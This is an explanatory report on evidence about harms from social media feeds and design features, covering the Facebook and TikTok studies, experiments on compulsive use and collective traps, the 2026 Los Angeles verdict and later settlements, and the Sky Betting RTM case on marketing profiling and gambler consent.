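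| Posts hidden | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 points |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, and the smallest was 0.001. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means about one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues argue that even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

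Because the software assigned users at random, this is good evidence that a feed can influence what people write. It is weaker evidence about mood, since people may copy their friends' tone without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that copying can't fully explain the results, because hiding negative posts also made users' own posts more positive. But hiding negative posts leaves a feed with a larger share of positive ones, so copying could produce that result too.

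The average is also a poor measure of the effect on insecure teenagers. A large effect on a few people could barely change it, as in the earlier example of the worried 2%.

Hiding emotional posts had a clearer effect on how much people wrote. Users wrote 3.3% fewer words when the software hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. These results give a company that wants people to keep posting a reason to favour emotional posts, especially positive ones.

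The journal later published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out of the experiment.

Experiments with body-focused videos resemble the Instagram case more closely. Griffiths and colleagues cite several in which young women reported lower body satisfaction or self-esteem after watching pro-anorexia, dieting or appearance-focused TikTok videos. In one, which showed seven to eight minutes of such videos, satisfaction also fell in the control group, according to PsyPost's *The disturbing impact of exposure to 8 minutes of TikTok videos*. The control videos had nothing to do with bodies, so some of the fall may come from watching any TikTok videos, or from answering questions about one's body twice. These experiments make a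 short-term effect plausible, but they can't show the effect of using a personalised feed for months.

### Do insecure teenagers look for this content themselves?

Meta's researchers noted that teenagers who feel bad about their bodies may seek out these posts. A girl who wants to lose weight might follow dieting accounts, and Instagram would then be showing her what she asked for.

*Dangerous by Design*, an investigation by the campaign group Tech Transparency Project, reports that Instagram recommended accounts promoting anorexia to users who had shown an interest in getting thin. Griffiths and colleagues describe a nine-week study of 252 female undergraduates, in which those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive dieting videos. They warn that the study's analysis did not separate changes within each woman from differences between women.

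The best evidence that people don't see such content only because they seek it out comes from TikTok. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) examined 1.03 million videos that the app delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. The feeds of those with eating disorders contained 335% more dieting videos, 146% more appearance-focused videos and 142% more exercise videos. Yet these users were only slightly more likely than the others to engage actively with dieting videos, for example by liking them. If active engagement were the main reason they were shown more dieting videos, the difference in engagement would probably have been much larger.

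That suggests the signal is watch time, as in the loop, but does not prove it. A person can also ask for something by searching or following an account, and may choose to watch a video to the end.

Interviews suggest that a brief look at a topic can be enough to bring up more content about it. For *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people aged 18 to 25 with experience of disordered eating. Participants said that content about disordered eating increased rapidly after minimal engagement, and that videos about recovery led to more harmful ones. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports that people in another study described being "bombarded" with dieting and fitness advertisements after engaging with related posts. Interviewees can describe only what they noticed, and researchers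 chose them because they had had these problems.

The objection also assumes that people want whatever they look for. Someone recovering from anorexia may search for support, linger on a photograph of a very thin woman, and wish the app would stop showing her such pictures. Young people in recovery have reported this difficulty with TikTok. The evidence for Instagram is weaker, because Meta asked teenagers how they felt but not whether they wanted fewer of these posts. Records of how often they pressed "Not interested" would help. If the teenagers who felt worst pressed it often and still saw the posts, it would be hard to argue that they had chosen to see them.

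### The experiment that would settle it

Meta's comparison cannot separate these explanations, because they all predict the same gap. The posts may have made teenagers feel bad, insecure teenagers may have searched for them, or the ranking software may have responded when teenagers lingered on them. Depression or something else may also have affected both their mood and their viewing. A larger survey would measure the gap more precisely without explaining it. Facebook said of earlier research on teenagers that its methods were not fit to evaluate causal claims. Juries have to decide without such certainty, and one in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive design features, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*.

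Meta could test this by recruiting teenagers who often feel bad about their bodies, with their consent and their parents', and randomly giving half of them a feed that ignores how long they look at body-focused posts but still counts follows, likes and searches. If the share of such posts in that feed fell from about 10% towards 3%, viewing time would explain most of the gap. If the share barely changed, the teenagers were probably seeing what they had asked for, or what the accounts they followed happened to post.

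Asking both groups how they feel about their bodies at the start and again some weeks later would show whether the changed feed made them feel better. Meta could then explain the difference between the two feeds and let each teenager choose one. Their choices would be far better evidence of what they want on reflection than their viewing time.

By the standard formula, an experiment would need about 390 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations. To detect an effect as small as the largest one in the 2012 experiment, it would need about 39,000 in each group. Meta has enough users for either, but it would first need software that can reliably recognise the posts in question.

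## Compulsive use and fear of missing out on social media: two experiments and a jury verdict

Ranking software selects the posts a teenager sees. Other social media features, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, affect how long people stay, whatever the posts are about. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury had to decide whether features like these had harmed a young woman. Two experiments by economists help explain why people keep using apps they would like to use less, or wish nobody used.

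### How the features hold attention

Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, so the feed never ends. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Both features remove a point where the person would otherwise have to choose to continue.

The chips model illustrates how much that moment can matter. If each item has an 80% chance of hooking the impulsive part of a user, she goes through four more items on average after the considered part would have stopped. If the page ends two items into that stretch and she must press a button to see more, the considered part then decides, so the average falls to 0.8 + 0.64, or 1.44 items.

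Notifications bring people back to social media. They also use variable reward, which is reward that comes at unpredictable times. Because messages can arrive at any time, checking always seems worthwhile, whereas nobody would have a reason to check at four o'clock if messages arrived only at six.

Unpredictable rewards also make a checking habit slow to fade. Someone who is used to finding a message every time she looks will notice as soon as the messages stop. But if she has only a one-in-ten chance of finding one each time, there is a 12% chance that she will find nothing in 20 checks even when her friends are writing as often as before, so she may keep looking long after they have stopped. Letters and email are also unpredictable, though nobody designed them to be habit-forming, whereas an app's owner can choose when to send notifications and test which timing brings the most people back.

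People design these features and then refine them through tests. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) compare social media with gambling apps because both are available at all hours and companies continuously adjust both through A/B tests.

### Is heavy use an addiction?

The DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, does not include social media addiction. It does include gambling disorder, so a behaviour can count as addictive under the manual without involving a drug. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in Los Angeles that social media use can be "problematic" but not "clinically addictive", as Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*.

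Economists define addiction differently, as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Neither requires serious harm, so a man who means to spend an hour a day on Instagram but regularly spends 90 minutes could count as addicted without being ill.

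Questionnaires can't establish how common compulsive phone use is, because the answer depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. In a survey of 1,933 American adults by Allcott and colleagues, 84% often or always had at least one sign of moderate phone addiction, and 41% had at least one sign of more severe addiction. The moderate signs included checking the phone immediately on waking, which more than 70% did. Yet only 19% felt that their phone made their life worse, and about 42% did not want to change how much they used it. Another 40% or so wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. That wish is better evidence of compulsive use than the signs of addiction are, because it shows that people use their phones more than they themselves want to.

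### An experiment with payments and time limits

The survey was part of an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) describe in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

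Habit and poor self-control both lead to heavy use, but researchers can tell them apart. If use is a habit, people who cut down for a temporary reason should keep using less after that reason is gone. If the problem is self-control, people should want to restrict their own future use. The researchers tested each prediction with a randomly assigned treatment.

To test for habit, they paid people in one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

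To test for self-control problems, the experiment let another group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not immediately override a limit they had reached. Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the experiment ended. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which a person with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

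Participants understood their behaviour better than they controlled it. Those offered the bonus correctly predicted that they would still be using the apps less after it ended. They also learned of the bonus three weeks before it began, and cutting down then would have made the later reductions easier. But they barely cut down in those weeks, responding only 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who take their habits into account. The control group underestimated its future use by about 4%, even with reminders of its past use.

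The two effects reinforce each other, because a lapse today strengthens tomorrow's habit. The bonus results allow a rough estimate of how much. A cut of 56 minutes led to further cuts of 19 minutes in the next period and 12 in the one after, or 34% and 21% of the original. If the effect keeps shrinking at that rate, a permanent cut eventually grows to about 1.9 times its initial size, so the 22 minutes from the time limits would become about 42. Allcott and colleagues use a fuller model and estimate that people would spend 48 minutes a day less on the six apps, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems.

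The 22-minute estimate comes directly from a randomised comparison, so it is more secure than the 48-minute estimate, which relies on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The effect of the time limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, whereas one might expect it to grow if reductions in use led to further reductions. Allcott and colleagues suggest the decline may reflect some loss of motivation. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits, so a tool hidden in a phone's settings would probably have a smaller effect.

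Here too, individuals varied widely around the average. By the model's estimates, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The bonus for using the apps less raised overall well-being slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. It had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. In their later brief, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. They compared this with estimates that a single platform gives American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, so by these figures people can use an app too much and still be much better off for having it.

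The experiment did not change anything inside the apps, so it can't show how much of the overuse comes from infinite scroll or autoplay. People also eat more junk food than they intend to, so overuse can occur without such features. Finding out whether a feature is to blame would require comparing people who have it with people who do not, and asking them in advance which version they would choose. In the brief, Allcott and colleagues call for more research to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones.

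### Staying on an app that one wishes did not exist

The estimates of $50 billion and more depend partly on asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it. This method can make an app look valuable to someone it makes worse off.

Consider a student for whom the possible situations have these values:

| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
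| Everyone uses the app, including her | −10 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −50 |
| Nobody uses it | 0 |

She uses the app because −10 is better than −50. To quit alone she would need a payment of 40, so an economist who asks only that question will record the app as worth 40 to her. But she would pay 10 for everyone to quit. The two answers differ by the 50 she would lose by being left out:

value of the app's existence = payment needed to quit alone + value of being left out

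−10 = 40 + (−50)

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. It can occur without impulsiveness or habit, since a student with perfect self-control would make the same choice and regret having to make it.

They looked for such a trap among more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. Students first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it. They then answered the same question assuming that all the other participants at their university had been asked to deactivate too. Finally, they said whether they would need to be paid, or would pay, to have every participant deactivate, including themselves. The answers had real consequences, because the researchers could pick a price at random and carry out the deactivation if a student's answer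 implied that she would accept it.

| What users were offered | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quit when others have been asked to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone quits | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

When these averages are put into the equation, the cost of being left out comes to about $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit, but only 46% of Instagram users would, so the Instagram average doesn't reflect the majority who would not.

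To check whether some students simply disliked technology companies or seeing other people on their phones, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people use without much regard to whether their friends do. Users placed a large positive value on maps even when asked about everyone losing them. The brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57% of participants preferred a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram, compared with 5% for maps.

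The researchers also asked users who wanted a platform gone why they still used it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% of these users for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. The fear may be accurate, if a student really would miss invitations, or it may be exaggerated. A company benefits in either case, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

The results may not apply to everyone. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to give up an app may think worse of it than others do. The researchers would carry out the collective deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study thought this was about 45% likely. Their doubt probably made the trap look smaller than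 it is, because students who thought the deactivation more likely placed an even more negative value on the platform.

A trap gives a company a reason to make life worse for people who leave. Suppose a redesign in the example lowers the value of being left out from −50 to −70, perhaps by moving party invitations into the app or telling former users how many posts they have missed. The student now needs 60 instead of 40 to quit, although the app is no better for her than before. More people stay, so an A/B test would favour the redesign. Bursztyn and colleagues point to the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone. These may sell iPhones by making it embarrassing not to have one.

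In *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, written for the University of New South Wales, Donaldson (2026) reports the stronger claim that platforms don't need to addict users if leaving is worse than staying. He gives the students' figures for TikTok as $59 and $28, which come from an early draft. This trap can explain why people stay, but not why participants in the first experiment would pay for limits on their own phones, because someone who is only trapped can already use the app as much as she wants to, given what her friends are doing. Poor self-control alone would not make a student pay for her classmates to quit. The experiments therefore seem to have found separate problems, though one person can have both.

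They also call for different remedies. A time limit can help with self-control, but someone in a trap needs other people to leave with her. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign that Allcott and colleagues describe in their brief, asks parents to promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the same school year have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a smartphone.

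### The Los Angeles verdict

A 20-year-old Californian, known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., sued Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok. She said they had hooked her as a child, causing anxiety, body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) and suicidal thoughts. She testified that she still felt compelled to sneak out of work to scroll, and that she spent long hours altering her appearance with the apps' filters. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial.

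In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so a claim about harmful posts would probably have failed. Her lawyers instead challenged features the companies had built, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. According to KIRO 7's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict*, they argued that features like autoplay could lead people to use the platforms for longer and less intentionally.

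Internal documents supported the claim that Meta knew of some dangers. They showed that the company allowed "beauty" filters, which alter a user's face, after employees and 18 experts had warned that the filters could be harmful. The filters are particularly relevant because Meta supplied them itself and they relate directly to Kaley's complaint about her appearance. Other documents dealt with the companies' efforts to attract young users.

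Meta blamed the plaintiff's mental health problems on a difficult childhood. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, replied that this gave the companies more reason to protect her. YouTube produced account records showing that she watched for a short time each day, and Lanier answered that, like many children, she often watched without logging in. YouTube also argued that it is a streaming service, not social media.

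On 25 March 2026, after more than eight days of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent. It found that they knew their designs were dangerous, failed to warn users and caused Kaley substantial harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and later added $3 million in punitive damages. The jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Split that way, the $6 million total comes to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube.

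In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies' request to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. As Sunil (2026) reports in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, Kuhl held that Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices and noted that the jurors had repeatedly been told not to consider content. She found "substantial evidence that Plaintiff was harmed by the design features of Instagram". Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube followed less than a week later.

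### Later cases end in settlements

Kaley's case was a bellwether, one of a few that a court tries first so that both sides can judge what the rest are worth. By June there were more than 3,300 similar suits in California's state courts and about 2,400 in a federal court there. If each of the state suits paid $6 million, the total would be nearly $20 billion.

No other bellwether has reached a verdict. In a case due for trial in August, the plaintiff settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then dropped the claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026). Jury selection began on 28 October for the next trial, which combined the claims of S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. They blamed their compulsive use on features including autoplay and infinite scroll. TikTok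 and YouTube had already settled with both. Meta settled with S.J. shortly before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, as The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports.

That left Snap, whose chief executive was expected to testify, but it too had settled by 2 November, according to *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next bellwether trials to begin in March 2027. The first school district chosen for trial has also settled with all the companies.

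The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every American state and territory and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Of that sum, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar agreements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. This condition addresses the risk that a company that limits teenagers' use on its own will lose them to a rival.

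Settlements are weak evidence of whether the apps caused harm. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and require its chief executive to testify.

### What a verdict can establish about cause

Jurors in a California civil case decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. They don't have to find that a company was the only cause of an injury, only that its negligence was a "substantial factor", which means that it contributed more than trivially. Meta says that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The verdict could be right even if that is true and Kaley's childhood caused much of her suffering.

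The jurors could not observe how Kaley would have grown up without Instagram, so they had to infer it from her history, the documents and the witnesses. Their verdict doesn't give the size of the effect or separate the effect of infinite scroll from that of filters. Because it concerns one person, who was not randomly selected from young users, it also doesn't show how many other teenagers the apps have harmed.

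A trial is better at establishing what a company knew, because lawyers can demand its documents and question its executives under oath. The jury found negligence, which does not require that anyone set out to addict children. Punitive damages in California require malice, oppression or fraud, but a company can meet that test by consciously disregarding a danger, even if it did not intend the harm.

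The experiments do not show whether social media severely harms a minority of people who started using it as children. Allcott and colleagues studied adults, with an average age of 34, and reduced their use for a few weeks. The small average effects they found on well-being are equally consistent with either answer.

Critics of the verdict object that nobody can separate design from content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick imagines an Instagram with every current feature but only videos of drying paint. Nobody would become addicted or sue, he argues, so the features do no harm without the posts, and Section 230 protects the posts. He quotes the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design choices and decisions about publishing other people's content "illusory". Masnick fears that the same theory will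 be used against small forums and search engines, since every site has to decide how to arrange its content.

The paint example doesn't rule out autoplay as a cause, because a feature can need interesting content to work and still cause part of the result. If a girl watches ordinary videos for 60 minutes with autoplay and 40 minutes without it, but never watches paint dry either way, autoplay still adds 20 minutes to her viewing of ordinary videos.

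The objection is stronger for recommendations than for autoplay, which can start any video. Recommendation software chooses particular posts, and a run of posts about thinness will affect a girl differently from a run about football. Kuhl told the jurors to ignore content, but they had to consider body dysmorphia, an injury that may well depend on what Kaley saw. Whether choosing posts counts as design or as publishing is a legal question that Meta expects to win on appeal.

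### Rules for features and for ages

Legislators and regulators can act without proving what happened to a particular plaintiff. New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from giving people under 18 an algorithmically selected feed without a parent's consent. The act still lets minors use the app, but restricts one of the features that may make it hard to stop.

In 2026 the European Commission also reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU law that sets duties for online platforms. The finding is a formal accusation, which TikTok can contest before the Commission decides. Allcott and colleagues cite it in their brief when they suggest that personalised feeds of short videos may now be among the most engaging parts of social media. Such feeds have spread widely since their 2020 experiment, so their estimate of 31% may be out of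 date.

Australia passed a law in 2024 that keeps children under 16 off the major platforms. The two experiments have different implications for this ban. If the main problem is self-control, a ban goes further than necessary, because limits or a less intrusive design could reduce overuse without ending other use. If the main problem is a trap, removing a whole age group at once has an advantage over personal time limits, because a 14-year-old who leaves with her friends has much less to miss. That advantage shrinks if many children lie about their age and stay. Neither experiment included anyone under 18, and Allcott and colleagues consider it unclear whether no use is better for young people than unregulated use.

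## Sky Betting and Gaming: marketing to a gambler who could not stop

A betting company earns what its customers lose. Someone who cannot stop gambling may therefore be one of its most valuable customers, and software that looks for valuable customers may well pick that person out. One such customer sued Sky Betting and Gaming, a British online betting company, over the way it profiled him and sent him marketing. The case produced detailed evidence about that marketing, and two English courts gave opposite answers on whether compulsion had undermined his consent to it.

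### Where gambling revenue comes from

David Forrest and Ian McHale of the University of Liverpool examined a year of online gambling in Britain, using data from 139,152 accounts at seven companies. The top 10% of gamblers supplied 79% of revenue and the top 5% just over two-thirds, according to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*. The data date from 2018–19, so they describe the market much as it was during the events of the Sky Betting case.

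Revenue from gaming, which includes slots, casino games and bingo, was also heavily concentrated. NatCen, the research institute that worked on the project, reports that the 20% of gaming accounts with the highest stakes generated just over 90% of that revenue.

Heavy losses don't prove that someone has a gambling problem, since a rich person may lose £5,000 a year without harm. Smaller losses can ruin someone poor. The data also covered single accounts, so they could understate the losses of anyone who used several.

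In a British survey published in *International Gambling Studies*, which Vixio also reported, the 14% of gamblers at moderate or higher risk of problem gambling accounted for 43.5% of spending. By those figures, they spent about 4.7 times as much on average as other gamblers. The survey covered all kinds of gambling, and many people at moderate risk would not have a gambling disorder.

Suppose a company ranks its 10,000 customers by value, and 200 of them gamble compulsively. In this invented example, 40% of the compulsive gamblers lose more than £2,000 a year, compared with 5% of the other customers. The company first selects everyone who loses that much, then narrows the list to those who usually bet after receiving an offer. This second step keeps half of the compulsive gamblers on the list and a tenth of the others.

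| Group | Compulsive gamblers | Other customers | Compulsive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Lose more than £2,000 a year | 80 | 490 | 14% |
| Also bet after offers | 40 | 49 | 45% |

Both steps are ordinary marketing, and neither uses information about compulsion. Most people on the final list still have no gambling problem, so the company could honestly believe it was simply rewarding keen customers.

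### What Sky Betting collected and sent

The courts call the claimant RTM to protect his identity. Adelaide Lopez, a lawyer at Sky Betting's solicitors, said on the podcast iGaming Daily that he had bet with the company since 2010. Legal time limits restricted his claim to roughly 2017 and 2018. SBC News (2025) reported that he lost £45,000 over a decade. By early 2019 he had overcome his gambling problem. Around that time, Sky Betting suspended his account on safer-gambling grounds, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026).

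RTM later asked the company for the data it held about him, and obtained much more through the lawsuit. Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that Sky Betting kept about 500 pieces of behavioural information on each customer and updated them continually. Its marketing team used propensity models, which estimate how likely a customer is to do something, such as try a new game. According to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, one model predicted which bingo players would take up side games, and another flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the company could improve its offers to them.

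The team also used customers' responses to its marketing to monitor its campaigns, a process the High Court judge described as something of a "continuous feedback loop". A company that relies on such a loop can mistake compulsion for enthusiasm and send another bonus to a customer who couldn't resist the last one.

From 28 July 2017, Sky Betting sent RTM an average of two marketing emails a day, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). At that rate, he would have received about 1,000 by the end of 2018. The emails offered bonuses and new products, or reminded him how much he could win.

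Sky Betting's models classed RTM as a "high-value" customer. The company had a separate system for stopping marketing to high-risk customers, but it never stopped the marketing to him. The High Court judge found that the system's financial triggers were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. The Guardian reported that when he stopped using the platform, the company was keen to "win back" his custom. Sky Betting's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk.

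### What the record shows about the models

The classification of this case as harm caused by AI is the AI Incident Database's own. The High Court judge wrote of "analytical and propensity modelling", which could mean anything from a simple statistical formula to machine learning. Sky Betting did use machine learning to look for problem gamblers, as its head of data science explained in DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers*, but that doesn't show that its marketing models used it too.

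People at Sky Betting decided to predict customers' value and market to them accordingly, using models to help choose whom to target. This evidence does not show that anyone set out to target compulsive gamblers. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, reprimanded the company for using advertising cookies without consent in early 2023. The ICO also found no evidence that Sky Betting had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

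It is also uncertain how much the emails changed RTM's behaviour. He says they made him gamble and lose more, but the trial judge left compensation for later, so no court has decided how much he lost because of them. A correlation between emails and losses would not establish the emails' effect, because heavier gambling may have led to more emails.

### The High Court's reasoning

In Britain, a company generally needs a person's consent to send marketing emails or to place cookies, small files that can track what someone does online. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, consent must be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes. The company has to prove it obtained this consent.

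On 23 January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in RTM's favour. She first considered whether he had actually understood and wanted what he agreed to. Otherwise, his consent could still be valid if he had freely chosen to agree without informing himself, as when a customer doesn't bother to read a privacy notice. Finally, she considered whether the company had enough evidence to prove either kind of consent.

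She found that RTM had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie notice without thinking, and had ticked boxes without reading the terms behind them. His craving to gamble had impaired his ability to choose, so he had not freely ignored the terms as a customer who couldn't be bothered to read them would have. She thought this "may be a fine balance".

Sky Betting had redesigned its consent forms in 2018, and the judge thought the new ones good enough that customers in general were probably making a real choice. But she held that the company had to prove that this particular customer had consented. She accepted that a betting company could never remove the risk of failing to prove this, however good its forms. She also confined the decision to the facts of the case and noted that the industry had since changed.

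The company responded, "We fundamentally disagree with this judgment," and added that it had made significant changes to its controls over the previous six years (SBC News, *Sky Betting & Gaming to consider appeal against data breach ruling*, 2025).

### Why the Court of Appeal disagreed

Three Court of Appeal judges unanimously reversed the ruling on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). Lord Justice Warby held that consent depends on what a person does, not on their state of mind. The company must show that the person did something to signal agreement, typically ticking a box, and that this act met the GDPR's four conditions.

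Those conditions also depend on outward facts. Whether consent was "informed" depends on what the company told the customer, even if he didn't read it. Whether it was "freely given" depends on the general relationship between the two sides, such as an employer's power over its staff, which may be too great for their consent to be free. A customer's private compulsion does not count. Sky Betting had not made RTM accept marketing as a condition of gambling.

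Warby relied partly on the wording of the law, which defines consent as an "indication" that "signifies agreement". He found the same approach in decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, which had rejected pre-ticked boxes because leaving a box ticked is not an act of agreement, and had judged information by whether it let users understand what would happen.

He also thought the High Court's approach unworkable, because a company can't know a customer's state of mind, however clear its form is. Under that approach, it could break the law every time someone with a hidden compulsion ticked a box, whatever precautions it took. The same problem would arise for a company selling alcohol, or for any business whose customer ticked a box under threat of blackmail.

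English law generally holds adults who have legal capacity to their decisions, even unwise or irrational ones. Warby objected that the High Court had made an exception without a clear limit, because it treated consent as a matter of degree but did not identify how much impairment would make consent invalid. If existing rules did not protect problem gamblers enough, he thought it was for the legislature to fill the gap.

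RTM had never argued that his addiction made his consent invalid. The trial judge had devised that analysis, and the appeal judges held that Sky Betting had not had a fair chance to answer it.

Gambling is less like blackmail than this reasoning implies, because a betting company records much of the behaviour that might reveal a compulsion, whereas a company has no way of knowing that a blackmailer is threatening a customer. Sky Betting and the ICO had proposed an exception for cases where a company knew, or ought to have known, that the customer was vulnerable. Warby rejected it, partly because the company would then have to prove either that the customer was not impaired or that it could not have known. This favoured betting companies more than Sky Betting had asked. He thought other rules, such as the duty to process data fairly, could address concerns about a company's knowledge.

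### What the appeal undid, and what is still undecided

The Court of Appeal set aside the finding that Sky Betting was liable, along with these conclusions about the facts:

- **Opting in.** The High Court judge had been unwilling to decide exactly what RTM did on 26 July 2017, two days before the emails began. The appeal judges concluded that he had most likely ticked a box agreeing to marketing.
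- **Cookies.** She had found that the company used cookies to personalise the marketing it sent him. The appeal judges saw no evidence of this. Sky Betting built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and used cookie data for advertisements on other websites, which RTM had not complained about.
- **Profiling.** She had held that profiling RTM for direct marketing was unlawful. That conclusion depended on her other findings, so it fell with them.

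The appeal judges did not dispute that RTM was a problem gambler, but held that this was irrelevant to consent. Sky Betting accepts that the way it obtained consent to cookies before the 2018 redesign was inadequate.

The case must return to the High Court because several of RTM's claims do not depend on consent. He says Sky Betting used his data unfairly and without enough transparency, and broke rules on how much data it could hold and for how long. He also argues that the data revealed a mental health problem and so needed special protection. Warby did not decide whether RTM's opt-in met the four conditions when judged by outward facts, and left that question for later argument.

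The Supreme Court may yet change the test for consent. On 28 September 2026 it gave RTM permission to appeal on some of his grounds (UK Supreme Court, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). He had asked it to decide whether consent has a subjective element, and had also complained about the Court of Appeal's procedure. The court lists these questions in its summary but does not say which it will hear.

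### Protection that doesn't depend on consent

For now, a person can validly consent to marketing by ticking a box, even if he ticks it out of compulsion. Clearer forms would do little for someone like RTM, because the High Court judge accepted that he wanted the marketing and perhaps craved it. Britain's Gambling Commission has consulted on letting customers choose which products they receive marketing about. This would help a football bettor who dislikes casino offers, but a compulsive casino player could still ask for them.

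Data protection law may offer some help. Warby suggested that it might be unfair for a company to process someone's data if it knew or should have known that the person's ability to choose was compromised. Sky Betting had also conceded that a gambling company could not use its commercial interests to justify marketing to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. But the High Court judge had not found that Sky Betting had such grounds in RTM's case.

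Customers have also struggled to recover money by claiming negligence. Lee Gibson, a landlord, sued the betting exchange Betfair over his gambling between 2009 and 2019 and lost. The main question in the Court of Appeal's *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025) was whether Betfair knew or ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. According to Gough Square Chambers' *Gough Trading Law Issue 127* (2026), the court found no breach of the Gambling Commission's code and held that a breach would not have voided his bets.

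A newer licence rule comes closer to what RTM needed. It requires gambling companies to stop marketing to customers, and to prevent them from taking up new bonuses, once the companies have identified "strong indicators of harm, as defined within the licensee's processes", as the law firm Harris Hagan quotes it. The rule applies even if the customer has agreed to marketing. Letting each company define the indicators weakens the rule. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction* requires companies to monitor spending, patterns of spending and time spent gambling, among other things, but this list does not specify how much of any of them should count as harm. The EU's ban on some AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities does not apply in Britain.

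### Using the same data to detect harm

Betting companies already hold much of the data they would need to look for harm. Researchers working for the charity GambleAware matched people's scores on a problem-gambling questionnaire with records of their play. People with higher and more erratic stakes were more likely to have high scores. High stakes also tend to make a customer valuable, so a model that predicts harm and a model that predicts revenue may rank many of the same people highest. The company can then respond by offering those people a bonus or by no longer emailing them.

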